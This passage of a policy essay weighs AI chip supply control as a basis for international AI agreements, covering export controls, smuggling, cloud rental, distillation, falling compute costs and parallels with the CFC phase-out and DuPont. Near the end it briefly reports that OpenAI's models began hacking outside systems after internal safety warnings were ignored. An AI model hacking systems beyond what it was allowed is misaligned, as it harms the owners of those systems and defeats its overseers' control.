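The United States controls only part of this chain. ASML, TSMC and two of the three memory makers are foreign companies, so American policy depends on allied governments and on rules that apply to foreign goods made with American technology.

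### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, controls a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of these goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. At least for training, this is a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

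Chips also go out of date, so a country that loses access to new ones falls behind within a few years. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip for frontier training a median of 3.9 years after its release. Plutonium, by contrast, remains usable in weapons for far longer than any government has lasted, so a country that already has it keeps its advantage.

Other differences make plutonium easier to control than chips. Bombs use up plutonium, so inspectors who account for all of it also limit the number of possible bombs. Counting chips does not limit the number of AI models in the same way, because the owner of a finished model can copy it without buying more chips. Chips can also be used remotely, so a Chinese company can rent ones in Malaysia over the Internet. Finally, the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls several-fold each year, while the amount of plutonium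 in a bomb does not.

### What chip control can improve

Chip control can reduce the number of actors that rules need to cover. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 companies, since few others can afford the chips. Chip control also makes verification easier. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder.

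The improvement in enforcement may be the most valuable. A country's threat to restart a dangerous race is hard to believe, but a threat to stop selling chips is more credible because carrying it out would do that country much less harm. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified rules on frontier AI could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would check random samples. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so a cutoff would hurt both countries, but China much more.

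However, China could not punish an American violation by withholding AI chips, because American companies design most of the world's supply. China would need some other guarantee before it signed.

### What chip control cannot improve

A shortage of chips doesn't reduce what an army gains from a good model. Export controls may even convince a rival that AI is more valuable than it had thought, because governments rarely restrict exports of what they consider unimportant.

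Chip control can somewhat reduce the forgone benefits, because it can limit new training without switching off existing models. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep using today's AI, and they expect that better monitoring devices on the chips would permit more safe uses. But their limits are severe. They would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, though the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that much. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Hospitals and companies would keep the models they have but give up better ones, and chip control can't make up for that loss.

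Even if two governments agreed exactly on how many chips each has, they could still disagree about whether a more capable model would threaten anyone.

Some political obstacles would also remain. In a discussion of AI Frontiers' proposal to place inspectors inside AI companies, one reader objected that national security agencies would resist inspections and could hide classified sites. Another replied that chip tracking could prevent secret sites from accumulating enough chips. This would work for chips that a registry had tracked since they left the factory, but not for chips that a government obtained before tracking began.

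Even Scher and colleagues do not rely on chip controls alone. Better algorithms would make models more capable on the same hardware, so their draft agreement also restricts research. A research ban is much harder to verify than a ban on large data centers, and it would apply to people who might own no advanced chips.

### How better verification changes the invented rating

The invented rating of a technology on six conditions illustrates how much these improvements could help. In one case, chip control raises verifiability from 0.4 to 0.8. In the last row, verifiability and actor concentration, the two conditions that chips affect most directly, both get perfect scores.

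| Invented scores | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chip control | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| Verifiability raised to 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Verifiability and actor concentration both raised to 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

When the scores are averaged, the gain of 0.4 in verifiability raises the result by about 0.07, however low the score for military value is. Control of AI chips can therefore make up for any unfavorable condition if it raises other scores enough.

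With the geometric mean, doubling verifiability raises the result by 12%, the same as doubling any other score. But verifiability can rise little once it reaches 0.8, while military value could double three times from 0.1. Perfect scores for both verifiability and actor concentration would produce 0.35, slightly less than the 0.36 from raising substitutes and military value from 0.1 to 0.2 each. Controlling chips can therefore make up for only part of the weakness in other conditions, and it soon reaches that limit.

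If the weakest condition decides the outcome, chips do not compensate at all.

Dasdan's Tragedy Index, where a higher score is worse, allows a similar test using published grades. He grades AI's number of actors as High and its obstacles to enforcement as Extreme, which contributes to its score of 3,981. For nuclear rivalry, the same two grades are Low and High. If control of chips lowered both of AI's grades to match, its score would fall to 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry's. This regrading is hypothetical and shares the weaknesses of his formula, but it suggests that chip control could, at best, make AI about as hard to govern as nuclear weapons.

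Whether chip control can make up for unfavorable conditions depends on the aim. Controls on nuclear material helped limit the number of nuclear states, even though bombs were extremely valuable, because suppliers could refuse a sale without the buyer's consent. The same controls did nothing to persuade Washington or Moscow to disarm. Chip control could likewise help keep other countries away from the frontier despite AI's military value, but it cannot make the leading country stop, because that country has the chips and would have to agree to leave them idle.

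### Export controls since 2022

The United States has tested the chip chokepoint through export controls, mainly on sales to China. Its experience shows what determined suppliers can withhold and how hard it is for a government to keep its policy consistent.

| Date | Change | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad restrictions on advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Revised rules on chips | Tighter |
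| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing plan, the AI Diffusion Rule | None; officials never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| Late 2025 | Partial loosening | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licenses for some foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

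The January 2026 change may matter more than smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, allowed officials to consider sales they had previously expected to refuse (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Its conditions cap total shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number that go to customers in the United States, and require buyers to screen remote users.

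A limit of half is generous for a country that American policy is supposed to hold back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would add more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. Control of AI chips helps only if Washington keeps restricting sales, and an American company can earn billions of dollars when Washington allows them.

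Smuggling is also large, though estimates vary widely. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. About 15% of that smuggled computing power, gathered in one place, would match the 100,000-chip cluster that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

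Owners of smuggled chips also have a strong reason to hide them from inspectors. Strict export controls may therefore make a later agreement harder to verify, unless the agreement offers an amnesty to owners who declare their chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

Epoch's smuggling estimates leave out Chinese companies that rent computing power from foreign data centers, which was generally legal for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China required a license wherever the company operated, but such a company could often rent the same chips from someone else.

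*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low figure is about equal to Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, and the high figure would be several times China's total domestic stock. Cloud providers could narrow this range by publishing their records, but they don't, and according to the post, they apparently don't share them with the American government either.

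The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licenses. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion, but American companies that file reports are exempt from this requirement.

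The new rule is a sensible response, but it is too recent to have shown results. It requires data centers to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but a customer may hide behind several companies. Enforcement has also been difficult. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore.

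### Chinese output compared with American

China's chip production remains far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

Even this small share relies heavily on foreign parts. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch expects to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM, and another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can supply. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

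China's obstacle then shifts from memory to processors. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory will grow from about three times Huawei's to nine times.

| Possible source of Chinese growth | Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output |
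|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM only, 2028 | About 1% of Nvidia's output that year |
| Also smuggling ten times its domestic HBM supply, 2028 | About 11% of Nvidia's output that year |
| Very rapid growth in Chinese memory production, 2030 | About 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028 |

Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, though this uses more power and needs excellent software. Its software is still a weakness. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not finish even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan has since said that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, a claim that *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is accurate, Chinese hardware can already support a near-frontier training run, even if it costs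 more.

Controls may also speed up this progress. Epoch notes that they push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips, and the problems those developers find can help Huawei improve its software. Greater use of the controls also gives Chinese companies more reason to replace the restricted chips.

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by less than the gap in computing power would imply. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so a sevenfold gap equals roughly two years of growth. Yet Chinese models trailed by only about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. National totals are a crude guide, because a country can concentrate its chips on a few training runs, but the difference suggests that rented chips, clever methods and copying have made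 up for much of the shortage.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Suppliers can control chips only if dangerous AI needs many of them. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

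Most of this fall has little to do with chips. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, only a 1.3-fold improvement each year. The remaining tenfold must come from elsewhere, such as smaller models that perform as well, better software and price competition, none of which export controls stop.

How fast costs fall depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. These figures measure the cost of using a model, which can fall much faster than the cost of training one.

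Barnett gave a range of 3- to 60-fold for the annual fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. In the earlier verification example, a university with 1,000 chips would have needed about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the computing power needed fell threefold a year, the university could start three years from now and train an equally capable model in less than four months. If it fell 60-fold a year, the university could start next year and finish in seven weeks.

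Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. By the time a government decides that an ability is too dangerous to spread, many people may already have hardware at home that can run a model that has it.

### Distillation and the 2026 accusations

Distillation also weakens the chokepoint. A competitor with access to a stronger model can train its own model on the stronger model's answers without importing the chips that produced them.

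On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique.

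Sources disagree about how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in this explanation, since it protects American prestige and the reputation of the chip controls. But if the official is right, tighter hardware controls would not address the main reason the gap has narrowed, and American companies would have to monitor their own customers more closely.

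Distillation is less of a problem for a joint halt than for a plan to keep a lead, because followers cannot copy models that the leaders never train.

### Training spread across many sites

A developer might also avoid large data centers by connecting many small ones. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that opened in December 2025, links 40 cities, and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. This evidence is weak because it comes from a vendor's blog, and the network's reported efficiency does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model on it.

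Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to find but does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A hidden run with 100,000 chips would require 6,250 sites if each stayed at the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Someone would still have to buy all those chips, connect them and pay for the electricity. So scattered training is mainly a problem for satellite inspections, while falling training costs threaten the whole strategy of controlling chips. Belfield says that big advances in either distributed training or algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling.

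### The case that the frontier still needs the most compute

Defenders of chip control reply that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips. If a discovery lets a company train today's best model with a tenth of the computing power, a rival with ten times as many chips can use the same discovery to train something better. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls increasing compute the key to AI progress, while acknowledging that algorithms and data matter too.

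The spending of leading companies supports this reply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. These companies know the cheap methods as well as anyone and would be unlikely to spend so much if those methods were enough to stay ahead. However, some of the money pays for serving customers, so a training run costs less than these figures suggest.

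*America First* goes further and argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model. It also discusses whether Washington could slow AI progress without China's agreement. Perhaps it could for a few months, but the slowdown would then depend on the followers needing stronger American models, and Chinese companies would keep improving their own.

Whether controlling chips is enough depends on the danger governments want to prevent. If they mainly fear a rival with better AI than their own, relative capability matters, and the controls remain useful for as long as the most advanced AI needs the most chips. But if AI above a certain level would help criminals make a biological weapon, the danger does not depend on whether someone else has a better model. Controls could then delay the danger only until AI could reach that level with few chips. A halt to prevent superintelligence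 falls between these cases because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need.

### How long the chokepoint could last

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking layers of processor circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due only in 2030. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips, made with a much finer process, in 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

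The Council on Foreign Relations is similarly confident and thinks China's chip shortage will worsen because demand is growing faster than supply. It assumes in its figures that Washington will not sell China millions of H200s.

Not everyone who doubts that control of AI chips will be enough expects a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models and are beginning to power training. One commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, if it masters EUV lithography and American data centers run short of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor think the chip bottleneck has already failed to stop existing AI abilities from spreading.

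These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because control over the supply of the best chips could last into the early 2030s even though control over any particular AI ability may last only a year or two. A treaty that relied on control of chip supply would have to be ready before that control ended, and Belfield warns that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. Scher and colleagues argue for acting early because supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait.

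If China succeeded in making its own advanced chips, the United States could no longer cut off its supply, but the chips could still be counted. China's advanced production would also depend on a few large factories and memory makers, which Beijing could open to inspectors if it wanted an agreement. Controlling AI chips would then require both governments to cooperate.

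## Substitutes, lost benefits and the interests of the AI industry

Governments that agreed to leave AI chips idle would also give up the benefits better models might have brought their citizens. People gave up little to protect the ozone layer because manufacturers found other ways to cool food and make foam. The largest producer of the banned chemicals expected to profit from the change. Frontier AI has weaker substitutes, and its producers have much more to lose.

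### Substitutes for CFCs before and after the treaty

When governments met in Montreal in 1987, chemists had known the likely replacements for CFCs on paper for decades, as Dugoua (2023) explains in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. These were molecules built like CFCs but with fewer chlorine atoms. Factories already made two of them, but one was too toxic for most uses outside foams and the other did not suit refrigerators. Nobody yet knew how to make the rest cheaply on a large scale or how toxic they were. The common account that CFC makers already had safe alternatives, which Sunstein shares, is therefore half right. Manufacturers had started to study substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, when they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

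Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 promising substitutes, and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Work on the substitutes was rare until 1987. In her main estimate, the treaty then raised the number of patents by 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gives increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually after governments signed, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would have rushed to patent them.

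The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the science. The rise became statistically clear only in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, after scientists had confirmed in March 1988 that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Dugoua found similar growth for substitutes that consumers never see, which counts against consumer pressure as the cause. But the new evidence could have led companies to expect tougher laws even without the treaty.

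Her counts also leave out most of what replaced the banned chemicals. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, report that only 15% of uses switched to other fluorinated chemicals. In the other 85%, people used different methods, stopped the chemicals from escaping, or did without the product. For example, pump sprays replaced aerosol cans, and electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed the manufacturing process so that boards needed no cleaning.

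The 1987 treaty demanded a 50% cut by the late 1990s, and companies could achieve much of that by recycling and wasting less, without having every substitute ready. Governments agreed on complete bans in 1990 and 1992, after research had made bans look cheaper. A government can therefore restrict a product before substitutes are ready, provided that companies believe they can develop them in time.

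### What DuPont stood to gain

By the 1980s CFCs were a poor business. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace this to the 1970s, when American consumers and regulators turned against CFC spray cans while most European governments did not restrict them. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed. Inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

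DuPont stood to make higher profits from substitutes for CFCs. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to close the CFC market. Most consumers would hardly notice the higher price. CFCs cost at most $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, so even at ten times that price the coolant would be a small part of the cost of an air conditioner.

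DuPont backed international limits in September 1986, before it had a full range of alternatives to sell. It expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and preferred a weaker international treaty that would also bind its European rivals. According to the campaign document *DU PONT*, the company's chairman was still telling senators on March 4, 1988, that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

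DuPont gained less than it had hoped. The electronics companies that bought its most profitable remaining CFC switched to methods that required none of its products. Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute.

Like DuPont, American AI companies fear rules that stop at the border. But DuPont risked a minor, barely profitable product, while frontier models are nearly the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. In a forum discussion that Dlal started, one commenter calls ozone an exceptionally easy problem because a few companies ran a few plants and could switch without much difficulty. Another replies that only a handful of labs make frontier models. That is a fair point about how few companies are involved, but it doesn't address what those labs would sell instead.

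### What could replace more capable models

A substitute for frontier AI would have to do the work of the next, more capable general model. Each option below keeps some of the benefits of frontier AI.

| Option | Benefits kept | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Everything they do now, probably at falling prices | Tasks and discoveries beyond their ability |
| Narrow scientific systems | Help with particular problems in fields such as biology | General assistance, programming and research across fields |
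| Slower development | Nearly all of them, eventually | What people would have gained from having them sooner |
| People and ordinary software | Tasks that people already know how to do | Low cost, speed and discoveries that have eluded people |

Existing models are the closest thing to a ready substitute for more advanced AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, most of the benefit of today's AI is still to come. But nobody can list in advance the benefits that a freeze would prevent. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI notes that people first encountered an AI that could understand language only four years earlier. Since then, AI has made mathematical breakthroughs and sped up scientific research. A freeze at that point would have prevented those gains, and few people would have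 known what they were missing.

Narrow AI systems might preserve some of the medical benefits. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence but cannot write a phishing email or break into a network. However, scientists still have to choose the questions and run the experiments. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, since one that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin.

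Slower development would sacrifice the least. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Ball, who signed the employees' statement, has an even milder slowdown in mind. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as saying that it would be temporary and that progress would still be much faster than it is today.

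A rough calculation shows what waiting might cost. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent half of those deaths and that a slowdown delays this by two years, at a cost of 10 million lives. Suppose also that the slowdown lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. On average, it saves more lives than it costs if it lowers that chance by more than

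$$\frac{10\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.125\%$$

or one in 800. If AI would instead prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year from every cause, the threshold rises to 1.5%. People who put the danger near zero will see only the cost of waiting, while those who think two years of safety work would reduce it by several percentage points will find the delay cheap. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a less careful country takes the lead in the meantime, in which case slowing down could increase the risk.

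Most CFC replacements were not fluorinated chemicals, and a substitute for an AI model need not be AI either. A hospital can hire more staff, and a bank can buy ordinary software. But none of the four options gives an army the advantage of having a better model than its rival, so substitutes help least with the condition on which AI already rates worst.

### Revenue as a measure of what people would lose

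Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, a pace that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is counting on much more growth.

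Investors are also counting on advanced AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic also claims a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output, and it is better read as a sales pitch than as a forecast because it includes everything customers might conceivably spend.

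These figures are a poor guide to what society would lose from a limit. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. He was counting everything that used CFCs, but a ban costs society only the difference in value between the banned product and the next best option. Similarly, a limit on new training would still let AI companies sell the models they already have.

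Revenue can also fall while the benefit stays the same. At the prices Epoch AI recorded, answers to a million hard science questions would have cost a customer $300,000 in January 2025 but only $400 by mid-2026 for the same quality. Free users add almost nothing to sales, even when they learn a lot.

Revenue also leaves out harm. A company counts a fraudster's subscription as a sale but does not record the victim's loss. Some customers also buy AI mainly to take business from one another. Two law firms, for example, might each pay for a better model and end up with the same share of business as before. Revenue is more useful for predicting how hard companies will resist a rule that would reduce it than for measuring AI's benefits.

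### The employees' statement and the September calls

CFC makers responded to the first warnings about ozone by attacking the science. Andersen and colleagues recount that a trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested the two chemists behind the theory were Soviet agents. By contrast, many of the warnings about AI come from inside the leading companies.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Their only request was that Washington back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

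The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They differed on how far to go. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race.

Company leaders went further on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. and that Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

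Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who would have offices and laptops inside each company and could watch training as it happens. He immediately committed Anthropic to this first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

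Neither of the two governments that matter most welcomed the idea. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

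- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The text leaves open the possibility of future laws but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start".

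None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly. The accord concerns careful development, which is much easier for a company to accept than delay, and no regulator enforces it. Karpf makes a related objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators paid by the industry, he argues, may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

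The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report supports his doubts, because an internal team that finds a problem still needs managers to act on it.

### Why companies ask for limits

Real fear is the simplest explanation for the calls. Even Karpf, a harsh critic, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. Employees who sign such statements may also own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. But warnings can be good advertising, since a product that might threaten humanity must be powerful. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that skeptics saw Anthropic's June warnings as a business strategy.

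Another possible motive is to bind rivals. Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, since the government would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. This is close to what DuPont wanted. It is also compatible with real fear, because a company that spends heavily on safety loses ground to competitors that do not, whether or not its leaders are afraid.

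Some critics go further and suspect the leaders of protecting their own position. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Patriot Post, likens requests for relief from antitrust law to a plan for a cartel. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls a pause convenient for a company that would keep earning billions while its competitors stood still. But if only the leaders paused, followers would catch up within months. A pause would protect the leaders only if it also stopped everyone behind them, including Chinese companies that no American law can bind. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety, which makes the cartel theory less convincing in his case.

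Companies might also want to spend less on competing with each other. After a profit in the second quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If Anthropic and its rivals all trained less, each could save money without falling behind. But Anthropic has already committed to spend $895 billion. It needs fast growth to cover bills that large, and a slowdown in capabilities could put that growth at risk.

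The threat of harsher law may be the closest parallel with DuPont. Berkowitz suggests that the industry's decision to publicly put safety first may be its only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of Congress were demanding action before the midterm elections, and Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. DuPont chose an international treaty over stricter domestic rules for much the same reason, and the treaty worked despite that motive.

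David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, that would prove the calls were just a bid for regulatory capture, meaning control of the rules by the companies they are supposed to restrain. This test cannot distinguish sincere companies from self-interested ones, because a sincere company in a race would also refuse to slow down alone. A company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. On Karpf's reading, Amodei's plan contains no such rule.

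The companies' conduct since the calls has been mixed. OpenAI postponed its share offering, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it kept seeking private money. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering, even though its prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings also help protect a company from investor lawsuits, so they are weak evidence that the company fears these risks.

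Political spending also seems inconsistent with the leaders' statements. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups that favor safety rules did well. The contrast suggests that much of the industry's money still went to opponents of strict regulation, though companies differ.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By December 2, after OpenAI had proposed a measured ceiling on capability, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic,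 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

Meanwhile, the race continued. OpenAI introduced a range of more autonomous products on the day of the White House accord. Anthropic released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Both companies had probably begun work on these models before September, so the releases do not prove that the calls were insincere. DuPont also kept selling CFCs after endorsing limits on them, and it announced a complete phase-out only when it expected governments to close the market to everyone.

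## Scientific agreement about the danger

DuPont gave up CFCs within two weeks of a scientific panel's report on ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. By then scientists could measure the harm and explain its cause. AI researchers agree about much less, though the governments that signed the ozone treaty were also less certain than people tend to remember.

### What scientists knew about ozone in 1987

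In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. For the next decade, nobody measured a clear loss caused by CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over their Antarctic station was about a third thinner each October than in earlier decades.

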